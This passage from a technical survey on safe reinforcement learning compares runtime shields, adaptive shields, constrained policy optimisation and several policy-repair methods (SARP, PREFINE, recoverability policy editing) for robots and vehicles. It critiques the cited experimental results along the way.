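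Oh and colleagues tested the theory on a small simulated car. One shield simulated each proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could stop safely. It had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. Another shield, which relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, had some violations, but fewer than the unshielded baselines. The final rewards matched or exceeded those of the baselines.

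Wu and colleagues provide a harder test, a game in which two four-legged robots compete to reach a touchdown line. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In the symmetric version, both robots try to score. In the second version, one robot attacks and the other defends. The table gives percentages from simulation.

| Training method | Shield after training | Symmetric: games won | Symmetric: games without a violation | Attack and defence: games won | Attack and defence: games without a violation |
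|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the shield | On | 76.5 | 90.0 | 77.5 | 87.9 |
| Episode ends at a violation | Off | 56.0 | 84.2 | 68.1 | 69.7 |
| Episode ends at a violation | On | 51.3 | 87.6 | 46.0 | 69.1 |
| Penalty for each violation | Off | 52.8 | 75.9 | 51.4 | 68.9 |
| Penalty for each violation | On | 53.5 | 89.2 | 41.6 | 76.6 |

Adding the shield after training usually made the other policies safer, but it did not make them win much more often. In the attack-and-defence game, the policy whose training episodes ended at a violation was no safer with the shield on, and its win rate fell by 22 percentage points. The maximum change in win rate that Wu and colleagues report, 7.4 points, holds only for the symmetric game. They say the results were poor because these policies had never learned to work with the shield and so kept proposing unsafe actions.

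With the shield in this experiment, about one game in ten still had a violation. Wu and colleagues also tested the robot against a human, with ten trials as attacker and ten as defender. The policy trained with the shield succeeded in 70% of trials in each role, while the best alternative succeeded in 50% as attacker and 60% as defender. Ten trials per role are too few to rank the methods with much confidence.

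A shield can also make training harder in practice. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that a shield can turn many different unsafe proposals into the same action. If a slight swerve and a violent one both result in braking, the learning algorithm gets no signal about which was closer to being safe. The theorem still holds, because it is about the best policy rather than how easily an algorithm finds it.

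Cao and colleagues propose blending the two actions instead:

action = (1 − λ) × policy's action + λ × safe action

The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as the danger increases. At λ = 0.5, the machine takes an action halfway between the two, and the policy's exploration noise has a quarter of its usual variance. The policy therefore becomes more cautious before it reaches the edge of the safe region, and the learning algorithm still receives useful information. A blend of two actions can be unsafe. If one action steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the action halfway between them steers straight into it. The design still allows a hard override for such cases.

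Training under a shield also needs the task's reward and enough simulation to learn the task, which someone repairing a finished network often lacks.

### When the shield's assumptions fail

A shield built on a wrong model can fail completely. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated mine pump in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The pump must run after the water rises, and must stay off after methane appears, because it could ignite the gas. They built the shield on the assumption that high water and methane never occur together. If both occur, no action satisfies both rules.

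During training, a policy with this static shield followed the rules in every run, but it followed them in none after Georgescu and colleagues allowed high water and methane to coincide. Removing the shield would not have helped, because the success rate of two policies that had learned to follow the rules without one also fell, from 100% in training to about 1%.

One solution is an adaptive shield that monitors the assumptions it was built on. When an assumption fails, a program weakens it to fit what has happened and checks whether the rules can still be satisfied. If they can't, the program also weakens a rule. It then builds a new shield. In the mine example, the new rule requires the pump to run after high water only if there is no methane. The adaptive shield followed the rules in every run, both before and after the change, with almost the same reward as the static shield.

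Georgescu and colleagues measured this success rate against the weakened rules. It shows that the pump never ran when methane made it dangerous, but not that it ran whenever the water was high. One rule had to be weakened because no controller could have satisfied both original rules, but engineers should still check that the program weakened the right one.

The same pattern appeared in Seaquest, a video game in which a submarine must not run out of oxygen. The static shield was built for a constant rate of oxygen loss, and it failed when the rate doubled below a certain level. The adaptive shield satisfied the oxygen rule in every run, but dropped some of the requirements to reach particular depths.

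The method requires assumptions written as logical rules over a finite set of states, which are difficult to write for a continuous quantity such as tyre grip. It also pauses normal operation while it computes the new rules. That pause is acceptable for a pump but not for a skidding car, which may already be unrecoverable by the time the skid reveals the ice. Assuming low grip from the start whenever the road might be icy is safer for a car, even though it will cause some unnecessary interventions.

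### Choosing between them

A shield alone is the obvious choice for a policy that nobody can retrain, such as a sealed network from a supplier. It also suits requirements that change often. An engineer can lower a speed limit in the shield by changing one number, whereas a repaired policy would need new trajectories, more training and retesting. The shield must be fast and its model reliable, and interventions should be rare or mild enough that the policy can continue afterwards. A robot arm that can safely stop on its path meets these conditions well.

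Repair alone makes sense if the machine cannot run a shield in time. The 0.39-second solver is too slow for a moving car, but it can produce training trajectories offline, where the delay does not matter. The repaired network then needs only 0.0003 seconds per action. However, it is difficult to show that the network is safe enough. An engineer would need about three million runs without a violation to show by testing that fewer than one run in a million has one. Without a verifier that covers the relevant states, repair alone is suitable only if occasional violations are tolerable.

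If a violation could kill someone, it is better to repair the policy and also keep a shield. Huang and colleagues tested their improved π0.5 policies on the sponge task without the shield. The policies avoided collisions in 80% and 65% of runs with familiar obstacles, and in 50% and 35% with unfamiliar ones. Better training had made the robot more capable, but it avoided every collision only with the shield on. A well-repaired policy also needs fewer interventions, so the shield interferes less with the task.

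Repair and a runtime shield can fail together. Suppose a repaired policy would break the requirement in 1% of runs, and the shield normally prevents 90% of violations. The combined rate is 0.1% only if the shield works equally well in the runs where the policy fails. It probably won't if both rely on the same dynamics model. A model that overestimates grip on ice produces training trajectories that are unsafe on ice, and it also causes the shield to approve the resulting actions.

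The shield that produces the training data can differ from the one that runs on the machine. An engineer could use a slow, thorough solver for the repair and a quick, more cautious shield with a separate model at runtime. The repaired policy and the runtime shield would need testing together, because an overly cautious shield could bring back the frequent interventions that repair was meant to remove. Each intervention in service gives the engineer a possible counterexample for the next repair.

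## Repair compared with fine-tuning and constrained learning

An engineer who has the task's reward function and a simulator can also make a policy safer by continuing its training. The simplest form of this fine-tuning subtracts a penalty from the reward at every unsafe step, but the engineer has to guess how large the penalty should be. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower region. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot earned its reward but spent a great deal of time outside the region. With a weight of 5, it spent little time outside but never learned to earn any reward.

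### Constrained learning

Constrained learning replaces the fixed penalty with a limit on safety cost. It describes the task as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which is the usual reinforcement learning problem of states, actions, dynamics and reward, plus a safety cost c(x, u) and a limit d. The aim is to

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d, where C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(xₜ, uₜ) ]

Here R(π) is the policy's expected total reward, C(π) is its expected total cost, and γ is a discount factor, usually just below 1, that makes later costs count for less. The cost is often 1 for each step in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise.

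Lagrangian methods still use a penalty weight, ν, but adjust it during training. The policy learns to maximise R(π) − ν(C(π) − d), and after each policy update the weight changes to

ν ← max(0, ν + α(C(π) − d))

The weight therefore rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Suppose the limit is 1 unsafe step per run and the best policy under weight ν has a cost of 4 − ν, so a weight of 3 meets the limit exactly. If ν starts at 0 and α is 0.5, the cost goes from 4 to 2.5, 1.75 and 1.38, staying above the limit in every round. If α is 1.2, the cost goes from 4 to 0.4, 1.12 and 0.98. The first update overcorrects, and the second puts the cost back above the limit.

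The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating such a method as a hard safety filter, because the policy may exceed the limit while the weight is still adapting. In one of Achiam and colleagues' experiments, a four-legged robot roughly met its limit until around iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the weight could adapt. In simpler tasks, starting with a weight of 1,000 kept the cost within the limit but could greatly reduce the reward.

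### Average cost and individual violations

A limit on expected cost allows unsafe runs as long as the average cost stays within the limit. Suppose the limit d is 1 and costs are not discounted. One policy spends a single step outside its lane in every run. Another stays in its lane in 99 runs out of 100 and spends 100 steps outside it in the remaining run. Both have an expected cost of 1 and meet the limit, but neither satisfies φ(x) ≤ 0 in every state.

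Some constrained methods come with a guarantee that holds "with high probability". In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, this means that every policy chosen during training probably has an expected cost within the limit, although a single run can still exceed it.

Setting d = 0 expresses the strict requirement, because costs cannot be negative, so their expected value is zero only if violations have probability zero. Learning to meet this requirement is difficult because the learner estimates the expected cost from a limited number of runs and, like a falsifier, can miss rare failures. Discounting also gives late violations little weight. With γ = 0.99, an unsafe state at step 500 adds only 0.0066 to the cost.

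With a limit above zero, a constrained learner can also increase its reward by behaving unsafely up to that limit whenever unsafe behaviour earns reward. In experiments by Achiam and colleagues, their method drove the cost almost exactly to the limit. An engineer who sets d = 10 should expect about ten unsafe steps in an ordinary run, not just in a rare worst case.

### Constrained policy optimisation

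That method, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), calculates a new penalty weight at every update instead of adjusting the old one. It first runs the current policy and estimates how a small change in the parameters, Δθ, would affect reward and cost. It then solves

maximise gᵀΔθ

subject to (C(π) − d) + bᵀΔθ ≤ 0

½ ΔθᵀHΔθ ≤ δ

where g is the gradient of the reward and b the gradient of the cost. The last line defines a trust region, which keeps the new policy's action probabilities close to the current policy's. The matrix H converts a change in parameters into a change in those probabilities.

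Suppose a policy has two parameters, with g = (3, 4) and b = (1, 0), so that only the first parameter affects the cost. If H is the identity matrix and δ = ½, the step's length can be at most 1.

| Current cost | Best step | Predicted change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on cost | (0.6, 0.8) | +5 |
| 0.2 below the limit | (0.2, 0.98) | +4.5 |
| 0.5 above the limit | (−0.5, 0.87) | +2.0 |
| 1.5 above the limit | (−1, 0) | −3 |

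In the last row, no step within the trust region can bring the cost down to the limit, so CPO ignores the reward and chooses the step that lowers the cost most. In every case, CPO tests the proposed step against its estimates of cost and policy change, and shortens the step if the test fails.

Achiam and colleagues prove that a more cautious update would never break the limit, provided that the first policy meets it. A policy that needs repair usually does not. The cautious update would also take impractically small steps, so CPO uses the trust region, for which they prove a weaker bound:

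C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest expected change in future cost, in any state, from taking one action from the new policy instead of the old. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound allows the cost to exceed the limit by 140. If each unsafe step costs 1, the highest possible discounted cost is only 100, so the bound says nothing. The evidence for CPO is therefore mainly experimental. It kept simulated robots, including a simple humanoid, closer to their cost limits than the Lagrangian method did, without losing reward.

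Achiam and colleagues add a second cost in most of their tasks, the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon, to leave a margin for error. The policy then receives a signal before the violation, much as a safety controller does with a longer horizon.

Unlike trajectory-based repair, CPO doesn't need a dynamics model or a safety controller. But it does need the task's reward, which trajectory-based repair does not, as well as a cost signal and new runs of the current policy after every update. Some of these runs are unsafe, so for a dangerous machine they have to take place in a simulator.

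The trust region also does little to preserve the original policy's behaviour. It limits how far each update can move the policy from the previous one, but after hundreds of small updates the policy can be far from the original. Behaviour that earns reward is likely to remain, but behaviour that the reward function does not measure, such as keeping a comfortable following distance, may disappear.

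### A limit on every trajectory

Boetius and Leue also maximise reward under a constraint, but they require every state of a trajectory to be safe. To remove the counterexamples found by the search loop described earlier, they look for parameters that give the highest expected reward while making the trajectory from each counterexample safe.

Checking this constraint means simulating a whole run for every candidate policy. Its gradient is also hard to use, because the same policy acts at every step and its effects multiply. If each step enlarges the effect of a small change by 10%, the effect is almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. Boetius and Leue therefore train a safety critic, a neural network that estimates the smallest safety margin in the rest of a run. A negative estimate means that the critic expects a violation. The repair repeats two updates:

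1. Train the critic until it gives a negative value to every counterexample from which the current policy still fails.
2. Train the policy to maximise reward while the critic gives every counterexample a value of at least zero.

The updates stop when the policy is safe from all the counterexamples found so far, and the search then resumes.

Alternating updates to the critic and the policy can bring back an earlier failure. Suppose the original policy swerves left into a wall. The critic learns that this is unsafe, and the policy learns to swerve right, where it hits a parked car. The critic then trains on the new failure and may forget the first one. If it no longer penalises swerving left, the policy can return to its original parameters. To prevent this forgetting, Boetius and Leue propose keeping the earlier unsafe trajectories in the critic's training data.

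The critic Boetius and Leue describe takes only a state as input, so changing the policy's parameters would not change its output until the critic was retrained. To guide the second update, it would also need the policy's action as input. Boetius and Leue leave experiments to future work, and no later test of the algorithm appears to have been published, so it is unknown how well the two networks would train together.

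### Repair through a predictive model

Majd, Clark and colleagues (2024) present SARP (Safety-Aware Repair with Predictive models) in *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models*. SARP needs no reward and changes the policy's parameters without first constructing safe trajectories. It uses a model that predicts a safety-related quantity, such as whether the robot is about to collide. The model is differentiable, so the training program can calculate how a change in the policy's parameters would alter the prediction.

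The objective resembles minimally deviating repair:

minimise ‖π_θ(x) − π_θ₀(x)‖² over the training states x, subject to the model predicting no violation

Majd and colleagues solve this constrained optimisation problem with the augmented Lagrangian method described earlier for trajectories, but here the unknowns are the network's parameters. The optimisation stops when the model predicts that every training sample is safe.

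SARP was tested on a simulated robot that had to reach different rooms in a hospital. The original policy came from imitation learning on half an hour of joystick demonstrations. The robot then drove at random for three hours to produce training data for the collision model. The repair needed no further driving. CPO and a second reinforcement learning method, which filters unsafe actions during training, started from the same policy.

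| Method | Runs that reached the goal | Safe samples | Simulation time, including demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 68.7% | 74.4% | 0.5 hours |
| SARP, quadratic penalty only | 89.8% | 92.7% | 3.5 hours |
| SARP, full method | 98.1% | 97.8% | 3.5 hours |
| CPO, reward only at the goal | 74.4% | 99.3% | 3.5 hours |
| CPO, reward for progress | 75.0% | 97.2% | 3.5 hours |
| CPO, reward only at the goal | 96.8% | 99.7% | 25.5 hours |
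| CPO, reward for progress | 92.6% | 99.4% | 18.5 hours |
| Filtered learning, reward only at the goal | 78.2% | 99.8% | 6.5 hours |
| Filtered learning, reward only at the goal | 94.1% | 99.9% | 24.5 hours |

SARP's advantage is speed. After the same 3.5 hours, CPO had barely improved the robot's ability to reach its goals. With enough time, CPO nearly caught up, and the remaining gap of 1.3 percentage points is too small to be meaningful in a test of 200 runs.

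The constrained learners were safer than the repaired policy. A sample counts as unsafe if the robot is within 0.3 metres of an obstacle, which happened in 2.2% of SARP's samples and 0.3% of those from the longer CPO run. The difference is only 1.9 percentage points, but the repaired robot was too close to an obstacle about seven times as often.

The result depends on the collision model's accuracy. When accuracy fell below 96%, fewer than 90% of runs reached the goal, although more than 94% of samples remained safe. A less accurate model therefore mainly made the robot less likely to reach the goal here, possibly because the model wrongly predicted collisions on safe routes and the robot avoided them.

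The paper describes the hospital model as taking only the robot's range readings as input. Such a model would make the same prediction whatever the policy did, so it could not be used to work out how the policy should change. The paper's general definition of a predictive model includes the action as an input, and the program presumably included it too.

Two other features limit what the repair can learn. The hospital model predicts only one step ahead, which may be enough for a slow robot that can stop quickly, but not for the braking vehicle in the earlier example. The training states come from the demonstrations, so they may not include the states the policy reaches through its own mistakes.

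The second application shows why someone might accept these limitations. Majd and colleagues repaired a policy for a powered lower-leg prosthesis. In separate tests, they limited the pressure under the heel and the rate at which the ankle angle changed. Learning by trial and error would mean many hours of mistakes while a person wore the device. SARP instead used recorded walking, and the repaired policies stayed within both limits in real walking tests. In situations that had been safe before the repair, errors in the predicted ankle angles grew by 2% to 30%, depending on the test. The study had one human subject.

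### Learning from safe and unsafe examples

*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) starts with a finished policy and a small set of recorded trajectories, 100 labelled safe and 20 labelled unsafe. It uses no predictive model and no new interaction with the system. A person can often say which of two drives was more dangerous without being able to quantify the danger.

The method adapts Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which developers use to fine-tune language models on pairs of better and worse answers. Robot trajectories rarely pass through exactly the same state, so ready-made pairs are scarce. PREFINE makes its own by taking a state from a recorded trajectory and sampling an action from the current policy. If the trajectory was safe, the recorded action counts as the better one, u⁺, and the sampled action as the worse one, u⁻. If the trajectory was unsafe, the roles are reversed.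 Training minimises

−log σ(βΔ), where Δ = log[π_θ(u⁺|x) / π_θ₀(u⁺|x)] − log[π_θ(u⁻|x) / π_θ₀(u⁻|x)]

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β sets the strength of the preference. Before training, the two policies are identical, so Δ = 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the better action's probability from 0.2 to 0.4 and halves the worse action's from 0.4 to 0.2, Δ rises to 1.39 and, with β = 1, the loss falls to 0.22.

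A second term trains the policy to copy the actions in the safe trajectories. Without it, the policy became safer but its reward collapsed within the first 10,000 training steps.

The labels are noisy because an unsafe trajectory contains many harmless actions and the sampled action may be as safe as the recorded one. Verma and colleagues try to measure this noise, but they count a pair as a mismatch when one side is safe and the other unsafe. The method needs pairs with exactly that contrast, so their figures are hard to interpret.

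They tested PREFINE on 12 simulated control tasks. The table averages their results across the tasks. A cost below 1 is within the limit.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.87 | 5.65 | 0 |
| Copying the safe trajectories | 0.57 | 2.14 | 6 |
| Preferences without the copying term | 0.44 | 0.96 | 7 |
| SafeDICE (imitation learning with a cost estimate) | 0.54 | 0.69 | 10 |
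| CPQ (constrained learning from recorded data) | 0.15 | 0.59 | 10 |
| PREFINE | 0.65 | 0.36 | 11 |

PREFINE has the best averages of the safer methods. It took about 1.5 hours of computing on one of the tasks, compared with more than 10 for SafeDICE and CPQ. Copying produced a policy that broke the cost limit in half the tasks, even though every training example met it. Naive repair also trains on safe trajectories, so it could fail in the same way.

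The claim that PREFINE retains "expert-level" performance is too strong. PREFINE kept all of the original reward in one running task, but reward fell from 0.93 to 0.66 in another and from 0.95 to 0.41 in a task where a ball has to roll quickly. Some loss is inevitable where the original policy earned reward by going too fast. However, PREFINE also lost 44% of the reward in the one task where it failed to stay within the limit.

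As in constrained learning, "safe" refers to average cost. A score of 0.36 means the policies still used about a third of their allowance. The experiments started with policies trained by imitation learning and used recorded rewards and costs to choose and label the trajectories, so they don't test repair of a policy trained by reinforcement learning, or whether human judgements would work as well.

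### Leaving the original policy in place

SARP and PREFINE change weights that affect every state. In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li (2026) avoid this by freezing the original policy and training a second network, δ, to correct its output:

new action = π_θ₀(x) + g(x) δ(x)

The gate g is either 0 or 1. When it is 0, the car does exactly what the original policy chooses.

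The method estimates two quantities to decide when to open the gate. The first, F, is 1 if the original policy would stay safe indefinitely from the current state, and 0 otherwise. The second, G, measures how quickly the corrected policy could bring the car back to a state where F = 1 without an accident. If the return takes n steps, G = βⁿ, and if no safe return exists, G = 0. With β = 0.99, G is 0.90 for a return in 10 steps and 0.37 for one in 100 steps.

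Guan and Li call a state recoverable only if such a return is possible. This is stricter than the definition in earlier sections, which required only a safe continuation. The method does not try to repair the policy in states that fail the stricter test. In one of their examples, a car on a motorway slip road can stay safe where it is but cannot get back to the part of the main road that the original policy can handle.

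In practice, neural networks estimate F and G. The gate opens when F falls below 0.3 and G is at least 0.1, and closes when F rises above 0.9. The gap between 0.3 and 0.9 keeps the gate from switching rapidly. Training rewards the correction network only for a successful return, so this training does not require the original task's reward.

In one recorded traffic scene, a car approaches a red light as another vehicle enters its path from the side. Under the original policy, the car brakes and the two collide. With editing, the gate opens three times for a total of 2.1 seconds, and the car speeds up and passes in front of the other vehicle. When Guan and Li removed either of the first two corrections, the cars collided. They do not say whether the light had changed by the time the car passed in front. Their definition of safety covers only collisions and leaving the drivable area, so a correction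 that made the car run a red light would count as a success.

They then tested the method on 1,708 simulated scenarios. The comparison policy used ordinary reinforcement learning to update all of the original policy's parameters.

| Policy | Originally unsafe scenarios made safe (of 244) | Originally safe scenarios still safe (of 1,464) | Unsafe scenarios in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1,464 | 244 |
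| Recoverability policy editing | 117 (48.0%) | 1,451 (99.1%) | 140 |
| Reinforcement learning | 111 (45.5%) | 871 (59.5%) | 726 |

The paper's abstract reports a 48% reduction in safety incidents, but that figure leaves out the 13 scenarios that became unsafe. Counting them, incidents fell from 244 to 140, a 43% reduction. Reinforcement learning fixed almost as many failures as the repair did but caused 593 new ones, nearly tripling the total.

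The comparison is strong evidence for the gate but weaker evidence against fine-tuning. Both methods trained only on scenarios where the original policy had failed, and the reinforcement learning baseline had no safeguard against losing behaviour that already worked. Adding safe scenarios or a penalty for deviating from the original actions would have made it a stronger baseline.

The gate never opened in 17% of the originally unsafe scenarios (about 42), so the method could not have fixed those. It opened in 5.8% of the originally safe scenarios (about 85). All 13 new failures should be among these, because the car followed the original policy in the other safe scenarios.

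Guan and Li prove that the edited policy is safe if every disturbance leaves the car in a state that is either safe under the original policy or recoverable as they define it. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics and exact values of F and G, but the tested version used estimates. Some of the 127 scenarios it did not fix may have been impossible to fix, and others may reflect errors in those estimates, but the test does not distinguish between these cases.

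The result is close to a runtime shield with a learned backup. The original parameters never change, and the extra networks have to run whenever the car drives. The method therefore suits an engineer who wants to protect existing behaviour and has enough computing power for the extra networks, but not one who wants a single safe policy that runs on its own.

### The approaches side by side

The next table compares these methods with the two forms of trajectory-based repair. The interaction times for CPO and SARP come from the hospital task and would differ on other tasks.

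| Approach | Data | Model | Needs task reward? | Interaction time | Guarantee | Protection of old behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive repair | Runs corrected by a safety controller | Dynamics model | No | New runs every round | None for the policy alone | Weak: the policy's own actions in the data |
| Minimally deviating repair | The same runs after optimisation | Differentiable dynamics model | No | New runs every round | None for the policy alone | Penalty for deviating from the original actions |
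| CPO | Its own runs, including unsafe ones | None | Yes | 18.5 to 25.5 hours | Bound on expected cost, often too loose to help | Limits each update, but not the total change |
| Repair with safety critics | Counterexamples and simulated runs | Simulator and learned critic | Yes | Untested | Safe in the model if a verifier finds no more counterexamples | Only what the reward measures |
| SARP | Demonstrations and runs for training the model | Learned predictive model | No | 3.5 hours | Predicted safety on the training samples | Penalty for deviating from the original actions |
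| PREFINE | 100 safe and 20 unsafe trajectories | None | No, though the tests used it to choose trajectories | None | None | Comparison with the original policy, and copying of safe trajectories |
| Recoverability policy editing | Simulated runs of scenarios where the policy failed | Simulator and learned estimates of F and G | No | Not reported | Safe return, if the estimates are exact and the dynamics deterministic | Exact whenever the gate is closed |
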